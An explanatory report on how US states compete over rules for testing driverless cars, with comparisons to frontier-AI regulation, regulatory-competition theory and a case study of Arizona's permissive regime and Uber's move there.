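# Competition between US states to host AI testing, and its effect on safety: driverless cars and frontier AI

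## Why states set the rules for testing driverless cars

In the United States, the states, not the federal government, decide whether and on what terms a company may test a driverless car on public roads. Nevada passed the first such law in 2011, and most states have since written their own rules. These vary widely. One state may require a permit and yearly reports, while its neighbour requires little beyond registration and insurance. State governments have also wanted the test fleets for the business they bring, and light rules, or even just clear ones, could help attract them.

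Since 2025, states have also been competing over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. Some states have passed safety laws for the developers of these models, while others have offered AI companies lighter regulation. The older contest over cars has produced more than a decade of records for judging how such competition affects safety.

### What developers test, and why they need the road

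An autonomous vehicle, or AV, is a vehicle whose automated driving system does the whole driving task (steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road), at least in some places and conditions. Engineers and lawmakers grade automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. A Level 0 car gives warnings or intervenes momentarily, for example with emergency braking. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but a human has to supervise all the time. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human within set limits, such as a mapped district or fair weather, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most commercial AV services run at Level 4. The important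 legal line is between Levels 2 and 3, because at Level 3 the human stops being the driver.

The level of a vehicle under test describes the automation its developer is aiming for. A developer may be building a Level 4 car that will eventually drive with nobody at the wheel, but at first the car needs a safety driver, who must watch the road and take over when the system fails. Driverless testing, with no safety driver in the vehicle, normally comes later.

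Developers begin with simulation and closed tracks, then move to streets to expose the system to the variety of conditions it will have to handle. They choose locations based on what they want to practise. According to Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations*, from about 2018, Waymo, Uber and General Motors' Cruise tested in California and Pennsylvania partly for the urban driving, while much other testing went to warm, sunny states because good weather was easier for driverless cars at the time.

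Testing driverless cars on public streets involves other road users who haven't agreed to take part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't write rules, took up this problem after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In its crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB accepted that unfinished systems will fail and examined what protects the public when they do. The board had already told the Department of Transportation that road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and that somebody should define what safe means before the tests begin.

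### Two regulators and a car that is its own driver

American law divides responsibility for road safety between the federal government and the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. The states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. This division worked well enough for about a century because the car and the driver were clearly separate.

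Federal regulation of cars relies on self-certification. The manufacturer declares that its car meets every applicable standard, and NHTSA does not approve the car before sale, though it may later test it and act if the declaration proves false. This system is only as good as its tests, and NHTSA had no test for how well software drives. States did examine drivers, but their licensing systems dealt with people.

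In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. In its reply, NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the software as the "driver", but Google would still need new rules or a formal exemption. The federal brake standard requires the brakes to be operated by foot, which software cannot do. Another standard requires certain controls to be within the driver's reach, and NHTSA conceded that it had no way to verify this for a computer.

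But Google's design was unusual. Most developers fitted sensors and computers to ordinary production cars, which raised few questions under federal law. The NTSB found that the Volvos Uber converted still met every federal standard after Uber switched off their factory-fitted emergency braking. No standard required emergency braking. Congress had also allowed established carmakers to test non-compliant vehicles on public roads, provided they agreed not to sell them afterwards. NHTSA could still pursue a dangerous defect, but it generally uses that power only after a danger has become apparent.

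States could fill this gap because no federal standard preempted, or displaced, their rules. The federal Vehicle Safety Act bars a state from setting a performance standard that differs from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance, but that clause doesn't apply where no federal standard exists. In its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016, NHTSA said that once it issued a performance standard for automated driving, states could keep only identical ones. It also expected its own work to become more like "licensing" the non-human driver. By the time of the NTSB's report three years later, NHTSA had not issued a performance standard for automated driving.

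In 2019, the body that drafts model laws for the states tried another approach to the problem. Its model act, which Buckley and colleagues describe, makes a company the legal driver of each AV, responsible for traffic violations as a human driver would be. States have adopted the act's provisions unevenly, and it does not cover research testing.

### Federal guidance without force

NHTSA did issue advice, in three editions. The 2016 policy included a model for state law that was fairly demanding on paper. A developer would apply to a lead agency in each state, file a safety plan, summarise the training of its safety drivers and show that it could pay at least $5 million in damages. The state could keep test cars away from places such as school zones and suspend a developer that broke its plan. The technical core of the application was still the developer's own declaration that it had followed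 NHTSA's guidance under controlled conditions.

NHTSA also "strongly" encouraged states to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government, arguing that a patchwork of inconsistent state laws could delay vehicles that might save many lives. This is a serious argument, given how many people die on American roads each year, but the agency was asking states not to regulate something that it did not yet regulate itself.

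The second edition, NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, replaced the first in September 2017 and took a lighter approach. It listed 12 safety elements, including crashworthiness, cybersecurity, data recording and the system's ability to detect and respond to objects. NHTSA invited each developer to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment describing how it addressed them, with "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". The agency also urged states not to write the guidance into law, in a passage quoted with approval by *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, a commentary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The third edition, in October 2018, extended the advice to other branches of the Department of Transportation. It suggested that states consider requirements for safety drivers but gave no examples.

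Few developers accepted NHTSA's invitation to file a safety self-assessment. By late 2019, 16 had filed one, while 62 held permits to test with a safety driver in California alone, so at most about a quarter of California's permit holders had filed. The NTSB found that the assessments varied widely in topic and detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the filings and evaluate them, partly to give states without their own engineers something to rely on. In August 2026, NHTSA's index was still titled *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*. It listed 26 companies, with a notice that a listing does not imply federal approval.

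Federal regulators still focus mostly on the vehicle. NHTSA acknowledged in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that its regulatory notices had dealt more with vehicle design than with how the driving system performs. It has since ordered companies to report crashes, and AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* describes plans to modernise the vehicle standards. Vehicle design still mattered in July 2026, when Amazon's Zoox won clearance to deploy 5,000 robotaxis. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA News Updates*, Zoox needed federal approval because its vehicles have no steering wheels or pedals.

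### Four kinds of state regime

The states set quite different rules, which are easiest to compare by what a developer must do before its cars go on the road.

Some states have no specific requirements for developers testing autonomous vehicles (AVs). Indiana, for example, has no AV law, so developers don't need an AV permit or have to file AV reports. The general vehicle code still applies, however, and can still restrict testing. Wisconsin has no AV statute either, but its transport department's guidance requires a driver to be in physical control of the vehicle at all times. A state without AV rules can therefore be more permissive than its neighbours towards tests with a safety driver but less permissive towards driverless tests.

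Arizona relied on self-certification. Under a 2018 executive order, a company that wanted to test vehicles without a driver had to send the state a written statement that they met a few basic conditions, but the state had no process for checking it. Companies that tested with a safety driver aboard did not have to send a statement.

Pennsylvania chose a voluntary permit. Its July 2018 guidance asked developers to submit training plans, measures against fatigue and inattention, and evidence of earlier testing in simulation and on closed courses. It also asked anyone testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the front seat or give the single safety driver enhanced training. All six developers then testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more documents or explanation before granting the permit. The state told the NTSB that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval.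 The sample is small and rather favourable, however, because the six companies were under close public attention after a death, and the NTSB thought that other states might need to make permits mandatory. Pennsylvania now allows AVs to operate with no licensed driver.

California requires a permit before any test, and its Department of Motor Vehicles reviews each application. Permit holders must report crashes. Once a year, they must also report disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual control because the system failed or safety required it.

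Insurance rules vary almost as much as permit rules. In *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a survey for the Connecticut legislature, Smith (2026) found that 19 states require only the same insurance for AVs as for other cars. In Texas, that means at least $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in a crash, and $25,000 for property damage. California's minimum is $5 million, and no state requires more than $10 million.

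### From Nevada's law to the present map

California followed Nevada in September 2012, when Governor Jerry Brown signed a testing bill at Google's headquarters (Reuters, 2016). The law gave the Department of Motor Vehicles until January 2015 to write the details, and the department adopted its first testing rules in September 2014. Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to testing by executive order in August 2015. Texas passed a law in 2017 that set statewide rules and stopped cities from adding their own. In the spring of 2018, Arizona and California issued rules for driverless testing a few weeks apart, one before the Tempe crash and one after. Pennsylvania issued guidance that summer.

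A bill to set national AV rules, which might have ended the differences between states, passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. In June 2019, by the NTSB's count, 21 states still had no rules on AV testing. The other 29 had some rules, but because Arizona was among them, the board warned against reading much into that.

More states have rules now. In July 2026, IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table kept by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, showed rules for testing or deployment in 36 states and the District of Columbia. Of those states, 28 allowed deployment (use beyond testing) of at least some automated vehicles, and eight allowed only testing. The other 14 states had no entry. Some of the 28 states have narrow rules. Virginia's, for example, covers only a pilot with driverless crash-cushion trucks at road works.

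Other counts differ because they define a rule differently. Smith finds AV insurance requirements in 38 states, including four that the IIHS table leaves blank (Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota and Oregon). Smith's list excludes Montana and Virginia, which have AV rules but no insurance requirement. Combined, the two lists show 40 states with some rule specific to AVs. States are still adding rules. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in place* (2025) counted 67 AV bills in 25 states that year, with new laws in Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia.

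### The question the rivalry raises

The Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA to States* (2016) described the states' challenge as encouraging innovation and attracting business while preventing the unsafe deployment of an immature technology. Companies, meanwhile, were "shopping for testbeds", as Axios put it. Drive.ai, a Silicon Valley start-up, took its first shuttle vans to Texas, and its chief executive described the state as a happy medium between heavily regulated California and lax Arizona.

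That remark suggests that companies don't simply go wherever the rules are weakest. Drive.ai wanted clear rules as well as light ones, and other developers stayed in California despite its permit requirements because their offices and the difficult streets were there. But a permissive state can still matter, because a company can keep most of its operation elsewhere and send only the tests that a stricter state would have refused or slowed down.

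In 2019, the NTSB found no comprehensive study that compared state AV rules with safety outcomes, and it would not endorse even California's or Pennsylvania's rules as the best approach. Much of the evidence on whether competition between states made testing safer or less safe therefore has to come from the terms individual states offered and what companies then did on their roads.

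## What theory predicts when states compete for companies

Regulatory competition means governments setting their rules partly to attract or keep companies that could go elsewhere. Economists and lawyers have argued about its effects since the 1950s, mostly in relation to town services, company law and pollution. Some expect a race to the bottom, in which states end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. Others expect competition to discipline governments as it disciplines shops. These predictions all depend on conditions, and it isn't obvious which of those conditions hold for driverless car testing.

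### Moving to a better government

The optimistic case starts with *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), in which Tiebout argued that people reveal how much they want public services, such as police and parks, when they choose where to move. Economists of the time doubted that any market could reveal this, because a sensible person would understate what they wanted and hope that others paid. In Tiebout's account, a family with children picks the suburb that spends on schools, and a golfer picks the town with a municipal course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer people come to getting what they want.

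Tiebout listed the strong assumptions that the argument needs. It assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and needn't worry about finding work because they all live on dividends. It also assumes that each town has an ideal size and tries to reach it, and that no town's services help or hurt neighboring towns.

That last assumption matters most for safety rules. Tiebout pointed out that a town gains when its neighbour sprays elm trees against disease and loses when its neighbour's policing is poor. Where such effects are large, a bigger unit of government may have to step in, and Tiebout gave the state police and the FBI as examples. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, proved a rigorous version of the theory, but only under assumptions that make public services essentially private goods.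 Without those assumptions, the towns may never settle into a stable pattern, or may settle into a wasteful one.

Tiebout was also writing about households, which live under the rules of the town they choose. A company that tests cars in a permissive state benefits from the light rules, while pedestrians bear much of the risk.

### Delaware and the market for company law

The debate's best-known phrase, "race to the bottom", comes from company law. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Most large companies choose Delaware and pay it fees. This business accounts for more than a third of the state's budget, according to WHYY's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds controversial overhaul of state corporate law*.

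In 1974, the law professor William Cary argued that managers choose where a company incorporates, so Delaware writes laws that managers like, at shareholders' expense. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked the capital market. If a state's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for the shares. The company would then find it harder to raise money, and a rival could buy it cheaply and dismiss the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose law that suits investors.

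Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, sides with Winter, mainly because of share price evidence. Eight studies had measured how a company's shares moved, relative to what the market would predict, around the time it changed its state of incorporation. All eight found gains, whereas Cary's theory implies losses. The gains averaged 1.28%, though in two studies they were only marginally significant. Companies that change state often announce new business plans too, which could explain the gains, but Romano had tested for this and found that the gains did not differ significantly with the type of plan.

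Winter's argument relies on the threat of hostile takeovers to keep managers in check, which is a weak point because states can pass laws that obstruct takeovers. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell found that states with more of these laws do better at attracting incorporations. Romano accepts that the laws are a problem but thinks investors can limit the damage. When Pennsylvania passed an especially severe one, institutional investors pressed managers to opt out, and most of the state's publicly traded companies did.

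A newer test came in 2025, when Meta disclosed that it might move from Delaware to another state. Delaware's governor fast-tracked SB 21, which made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and whoever controls it (Bloomberg Government, *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift*, 2026). Kahan and Rock attribute the breakdown in Delaware's usual lawmaking partly to the rise of companies with special voting shares, whose controllers can credibly threaten to leave (*The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking*, 2025).

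Investors seem to have disliked the change. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere and found that the Delaware group's share prices fell by 1.4% relative to the others when the bill became public. Delaware companies with special voting shares fell a further 2.3%. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025), two economists from the consultancy Charles River Associates found no difference in share price performance between Delaware and other companies in the S&P 500 over the five weeks from the bill's introduction to its signing. But they described their analysis as simple and didn't adjust for differences between companies. Khoo and Tallarita's test is stronger because they did adjust for these differences and found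 the largest losses where Cary's theory predicts them, though share prices over a short window can also reflect unrelated news.

Few companies left Delaware. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) counted 18 Delaware companies that proposed to move between January and October 2025, 13 of them to Nevada. Delaware had two-thirds of the Fortune 500 in 2024. A state may rewrite its law because companies threaten to leave, even if hardly any do, so a count of departures would not capture the threat's effect.

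It is doubtful how much of this applies to road testing. A company can change its state of incorporation with paperwork and a vote, but moving a test fleet takes garages, maps and trained staff, so the threat to leave is weaker. The protection against bad rules is weaker too. Romano argues that company law has no significant effect on outsiders, because its costs fall on managers and shareholders, and shareholders can sell. Road testing also puts pedestrians at risk, and they can't protect themselves by selling shares. Insurers, future customers and the company's own fear of a crash may provide some of the discipline that investors provide in Winter's account, but they may not provide all of it.

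### Pollution, where the harm falls on residents

Factories are a closer comparison to test cars, since weak rules for either can harm people nearby. In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), Oates and Schwab built a model in which local governments compete for industry with two tools, a tax on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. A laxer standard attracts capital, which raises wages, but the residents who earn those wages also breathe the dirtier air. In the model, they relax the standard only until the next small rise in wages is no longer worth the added pollution. That standard is also the best one for society as a whole, so competition does no damage.

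The result does not hold if the winners and losers are different people. Workers who form a majority may vote for dirtier air than their retired neighbours would accept. The result also fails if the government relies on taxing capital. Each new plant then brings in tax revenue as well as wages, which gives officials a reason to relax the standard further.

Revesz, a law professor at New York University, used this kind of reasoning against federal environmental law in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). Lawyers had long justified federal minimum standards as a way to stop a race to the bottom. Revesz asked why competition should be good among sellers of ordinary goods but bad among states, which in effect sell the right to locate within their borders. He also argued that a federal minimum might not stop a race even if one existed, because states that could no longer compete on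 pollution could compete on taxes or workplace safety.

In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz calls the race argument flawed as a general case for federal minimums but accepts an argument based on spillover harm, which falls on people outside the state that made the rule. Revesz calls this second argument "analytically unimpeachable" where states cannot bargain with each other. A state whose smoke blows across the border keeps the jobs and tax revenue while its neighbour gets the smoke. Revesz adds that the federal statutes have done little about this problem and may have made it worse. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, leaves an important role for decentralised standards, but only under certain circumstances.

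Several law professors replied to Revesz in the mid-1990s. Kirsten Engel argued that real states rarely meet the model's conditions, and used a survey of state officials to show that worries about losing industry affected their decisions. Swire defended the idea of a race but also gave reasons for federal regulation that don't depend on one, including the waste of having every state build its own expert agency. Swire thought the argument about waste had weakened for pollution, because many states had by then built large agencies. It is stronger for driverless cars, where the NTSB worried about states with no engineers to assess a company's claims.

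### A game with two states

A made-up example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose states A and B both want a company's test programme, which is worth 10 to the state that hosts it. Each state chooses strict or lax rules. The laxer state gets the whole programme, but if both choose the same rules, they split it and get 5 each. Lax rules also cause harm, and *h* is the part of that harm that falls on the state that chose them.

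If B is strict, A gets 5 by being strict too and 10 − *h* by being lax. If B is lax, A gets nothing by being strict and 5 − *h* by being lax too. Either way, A does best by being lax when *h* is below 5 and strict when *h* is above 5. The same is true for B. The table shows A's result in three cases.

| Harm caused by one state's lax rules | A's choice | Result if B is strict | Result if B is lax |
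|---|---|---|---|
| 3, all at home | Strict | 5 | 0 |
| 3, all at home | Lax | 7 | 2 |
| 12, all at home | Strict | 5 | 0 |
| 12, all at home | Lax | −2 | −7 |
| 12, with 3 at home and 9 in the other state | Strict | 5 | −9 |
| 12, with 3 at home and 9 in the other state | Lax | 7 | −7 |

When the harm is 3 and stays in-state, both states choose lax rules and end up with 2 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had stayed strict. This is a fairly mild race to the bottom. When the harm is 12 and stays in-state, each state stays strict whatever the other does, so neither needs a federal law to make it do so.

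If the total harm stays at 12 but only a quarter of it falls at home, each state weighs a harm of 3 against a gain of 5 and goes lax. Each then suffers 3 from its own rules and 9 from its neighbour's, so both finish at −7, an outcome they avoided when each bore all of its own harm. If the 9 fell on states outside the game, A and B would still go lax, and each would finish at 2.

The game treats the prize as fixed, so lax rules only move tests from one state to another. This leaves out what Revesz would consider the main point, that the prize could grow if lighter rules led to more testing or got a life-saving technology onto the road sooner. With *h* at 3, two lax states would do better than two strict ones if laxity added more than 6 to the 10 they share. Much of the argument over driverless cars is about how much laxity would add, and nobody has measured that well.

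The game also assumes that a lax state suffers the full harm however few cars are tested there. Suppose instead that harm rises with the amount of testing, so that under lax rules a full programme does 8 units of harm to the host state and half a programme does 4. State A would then stay strict if its neighbour were strict (for a payoff of 5 rather than 2) and go lax if its neighbour were lax (for a payoff of 1 rather than 0). Each state does best by copying the other, and the outcome depends heavily on which one moves first.

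Officials estimate *h* themselves, and they can easily put it below 5 when a careful estimate would put it above. A governor gets the announcement and the jobs at once, while a serious crash is unlikely in any given month and may happen under a later governor. Officials will probably raise their estimate quickly after a death on a local street.

Most of the direct harm from a test car falls on people in the state that admitted it, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt people in any state. By this reasoning, a state has a fairly strong motive of its own to keep car testing safe. Some harm still crosses state lines. A bad crash in one state can damage public trust everywhere, and a company may bring habits it learned under light rules to the next state.

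### When the strict rule spreads

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described pressure in the opposite direction, where a large market's strict rule spreads. He called this the California effect. Federal law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers could not ignore a market that large. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits towards California's and again let California set stricter ones. Other states could choose either set.

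Trade between countries can work in a similar way. Saikawa, in *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, cites an argument that companies in exporting countries adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, when their main export markets use it.

The effect depends on a product that crosses borders. A new car sold in California has to meet California's limits wherever it was built, and one design for every state is often cheaper than two. A California testing permit governs only what a company does on that state's streets, so the company can put a trained driver in every car there and none in its cars in Arizona. Vogel's mechanism therefore applies better to rules about how a vehicle is built than to rules about how a company tests it. A strict testing rule could still spread if other states copied it, or if companies came to value the permit as a credential, as Pennsylvania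 officials said companies there did.

### What happened with environmental rules

Environmental law offers the largest body of evidence, because many states have enforced the same federal programmes for decades. In a survey of state clean-air programmes published in 2001, Matthew Potoski found that a substantial number of states exceeded the federal standards across a broad variety of programmes. He linked the stricter programmes statistically to what citizens wanted and found no sign that economic pressure had weakened them.

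This is good evidence against the crudest version of the theory, in which every state lowers its standards to the legal minimum. It doesn't show how strict the states would have been without competition, since a state that exceeds the federal standard by a little might otherwise have exceeded it by a lot. The federal minimum had also already ruled out the weakest standards, and AV testing has no such minimum.

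A better test follows states over time and looks for a lopsided reaction. In a race to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its rivals should ease off, while a laxer state has no reason to tighten. If states move towards their rivals in both directions, they may just be learning from each other. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, tested for the lopsided pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules, using the gap between each state's enforcement and that of competing states in its region to predict what the state did. The reaction was lopsided, with states responding to the gap when they were stricter than their competitors.

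Konisky (2007) ran a similar test in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, using federal air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the one-sided way that a race to the bottom would predict. The politics blog Good Authority cited the paper as a reason to doubt the race to the bottom.

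In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of enforcement of surface-mining and air-pollution rules. They found the lopsided pattern in both programmes, and for mining it was stronger under Republican presidents. This study deserves more weight than Konisky's earlier one because it covers more than twice as many years. It strengthens the evidence for a race to the bottom in enforcement, although it covers only two programmes.

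States have also engaged in something like a race to the bottom in their statutes. Many have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, used differences in the timing and breadth of these laws to show that economic competition between states drove their spread. This finding and Potoski's evidence of strict states can both be true, because voters push some states to regulate more strictly while competition pushes others to regulate less.

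In *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, Konisky also used a survey of state environmental managers and found that they were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. This makes the mechanism plausible, although officials can worry about industry without giving in to it.

All of this research measures what governments did or what officials thought. A state can cut inspections to please companies that never intended to move, and fewer inspections need not mean dirtier water if the mines behave as before. The work on enforcement suggests that comparing only the text of AV laws could be misleading, because two states may apply identical statutes very differently.

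### Four questions for the driverless-car record

Competition between states could have made testing more dangerous only if a series of things happened, and evidence that one of them happened is weak evidence that the next did.

1. **Did a state change its rules because of a rival?** Timing alone is weak evidence, since states also copy good ideas and react to the same news. Better evidence would be officials who named the rival, or a company that threatened to leave before the rules changed.

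2. **Did companies move?** The useful measure is where they drove their test miles, especially without a safety driver, and not where they kept their headquarters. Even then, a move to a permissive state doesn't prove that its rules were the attraction.

3. **Did their safety practice differ by state?** The cleanest comparison is one company in two states at about the same time: how many people it put in each car, how it trained and watched them, and what it required before it took them out. If the company did the same in both places, the difference in law may not have mattered much.

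4. **Did harm differ?** An answer needs crashes per mile, on similar roads, with similar reporting. A permissive state may look safe because it collects fewer reports. Deaths are hard to miss but, in test programmes, too rare to support much of a comparison.

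## Arizona's bid for test fleets, 2015 to today

Arizona let driverless-car companies test on public roads without applying for a permit or filing reports, and its officials advertised this as a reason to leave California. Bloomberg's *Arizona Streets Open To Self-Driving Cars* (Coppola, Beene and Hull, 2018) reported that the state had done more than any other to welcome tests of unproven driving software. Arizona set its terms in executive orders in 2015 and 2018 and a statute in 2021, none of which created a technical review of the cars.

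### An order without an application

Doug Ducey, a Republican, became governor in January 2015 and sided with Uber within weeks. A local regulator was planning a sting on Uber and Lyft drivers, whose services were then illegal, according to the New York Times article *How Arizona became a driverless car utopia* (2017). Ducey ordered a state agency to stop citing Uber's drivers. He then pushed through a law legalising ride-hailing, which his Republican predecessor had vetoed the year before, according to ABC15's *Emails detail close relationship between Governor Ducey and Uber*.

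Arizona issued Executive Order 2015-09 on 25 August 2015. According to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, it required state agencies to support AV testing and encouraged universities to run pilot programmes. The NTSB found that the order's only safety requirement for the driving system was that somebody, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, should direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. That person needed a driving licence and the company's authorisation. Arizona therefore allowed cars with nobody in them more than two and a half years before California did.

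Under the order, developers did not have to apply to the state, explain how they trained their safety drivers, or report crashes and disengagements.

The order created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, but oversight was hardly its purpose. In Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*, Kevin Biesty, a committee member from the state transportation department, said that members were looking for ways to advance the technology and remove any regulation that could get in its way. The committee first met on 15 August 2016, almost a year after the order. Its *Minutes* (2016) record a 42-minute meeting with introductions, a slide presentation on "Autonomous Vehicles 101" and public comments, including one person's worry about hackers. Members agreed to meet again in October and possibly visit a Google site, but according to 12 News,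 a Phoenix television station, they never met again.

Four days after that meeting, an Uber executive emailed Ducey's deputy chief of staff to say that the company would start testing some self-driving functions that weekend, with safety drivers at the wheel. The executive also asked for the name of "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police whom Uber could tell. The Guardian, which first reported the emails in 2018, took them as evidence of secret testing. The governor's office denied this, pointing out that the order was a year old and that a local newspaper had reported that same week on self-driving cars on Arizona's roads. 12 News, which obtained several dozen of the emails through its own records request, also doubted that the tests were secret, but added that companies did not have to disclose anything about how the tests went.

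The emails are better evidence that the state was courting Uber. According to ABC15, Ducey's staff set up meetings for the company, helped its executives reach Phoenix officials about an airport ban, and had the governor's office tweet a message Uber suggested about its food delivery service. Uber invited one senior aide to work from its San Francisco offices. Neither station reported an email in which an official asked how well the cars drove or how Uber trained the people in them.

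### Uber's move from San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop the same day, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Uber refused to apply for a permit. It argued that its cars still needed an operator in the driver's seat and so did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. Under that reading, the permit would have covered almost none of the cars it was meant for, because developers normally start testing with someone at the wheel. Uber also warned that it might take the cars somewhere with friendlier rules.

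A week after the launch, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). The next morning the cars left for Arizona by truck. An Uber spokesperson told Kokalitcheva (2016) that the company was "excited to have the support of Governor Ducey".

Ducey said, "California may not want you, but we do," and added the hashtag #ditchcalifornia to a tweet reproduced in Consumer Watchdog's *Arizona Became Self-Driving Proving Ground Before Uber’s Deadly Crash*. The Arizona Department of Transportation told other companies in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that part of the state's appeal was that "there are no special permits or licensing required".

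Uber's move from California to Arizona is the clearest case of a company taking test cars from a strict state to a lax one, but it doesn't show a state weakening its rules to attract them. Arizona's order was already 16 months old, and Uber was already testing there. According to Fortune (2016), it was unclear whether the move was a direct reaction to the dispute over California's permit requirement. California kept the requirement, and by March 2018 Uber held a permit and was testing there again. It decided not to renew the permit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

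### A written statement that nobody checked

Ducey signed Executive Order 2018-04 on 1 March 2018. If a person was in the vehicle, a company only had to follow existing laws and the transportation department's rules. If nobody was in it, the company had to acknowledge in writing that:

- the vehicle met federal safety standards or had an exemption from them;
- it would reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the driving system failed;
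- it met the state's registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

The order also required the cars to obey traffic law and allowed police to cite the company if they didn't, the Arizona Daily Star reported. It required the state's Department of Public Safety to develop a protocol for police and other emergency workers dealing with a driverless car. A police lieutenant in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb with many test cars, had said the previous October that no such protocol existed, according to Phoenix New Times' *New Rules*.

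Nobody verified the statements, which contained little that officials could check. A company had to acknowledge that its car would stop safely after a failure, but it did not have to supply the test results behind that claim. The transportation department could order a company to stop operating its cars if it filed no statement. The first acknowledgement concerned the vehicle more than its driving, because no federal standard covered how well software drives. Arizona's definition of a minimal risk condition resembled the one in NHTSA's 2017 guidance, but the state did not require the safety self-assessment that the guidance invited companies to publish.

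Observers disagreed about whether the order tightened the rules. Phoenix New Times announced the end of Arizona's "Wild West". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Coppola and colleagues that the governor was trying to "facilitate more rather than less", because the order allowed commercial robotaxi services as well as tests. Both were partly right, since the order required companies to file a document they hadn't needed before but also gave them a clearer legal basis for carrying passengers. Waymo, which according to Smart Cities Dive had obtained an Arizona ride-service permit early that year, was well placed to benefit.

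Arizona issued the order a few days after California's Office of Administrative Law cleared rules for driverless testing, so the timing looked like rivalry. The Next Web's *States are competing to get autonomous vehicles on the road* (2018) treated the order as a sign that the states were racing. Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, cited rapid technical progress and the new federal guidance. Neither explanation is proven, but Arizona's 2015 order had already legalised empty cars, so the state wasn't racing to do that.

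### The case for Arizona's approach, and the case against

Ian Adams of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made an early case for Arizona in The Hill's *Waymo’s Arizona rollout is a black eye for the Golden State*. He wrote that California presumed companies could not do something until the state expressly allowed it, and that its regulators then missed their own deadline for the rules. Waymo, a Californian company, therefore "had no choice" but to take its most advanced tests to Arizona. Adams argued that the real harm of California's caution was that a technology that could save lives would reach Californians later.

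The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, now promotes the "Arizona Model" to other states. *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona’s Free-Market Fast Lane* (Norman, 2025) argues that people who want advance regulation should have to show why companies may not proceed by trial and error. It also credits Arizona with giving companies one predictable set of rules instead of a different one in each city, and cites Waymo's low crash rates as evidence that the cars are safe. The institute's president has since made a similar pitch to Tesla in *Arizona — not China — is the best place for Tesla’s self-driving future* (Riches, 2025).

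Critics objected that Arizona was letting companies experiment on people who had not consented. "When there's no sheriff in town, people get killed," John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog told Coppola and colleagues after the Tempe crash. The Next Web called for national rules so that states could not undercut one another. Other states were trying to compete. German Marshall Fund's *How Not To Prepare For the Self-Driving Revolution* quotes Virginia's transportation chief inviting any company to run a pilot there because the state had no rules against it. The NTSB later listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the Tempe crash.

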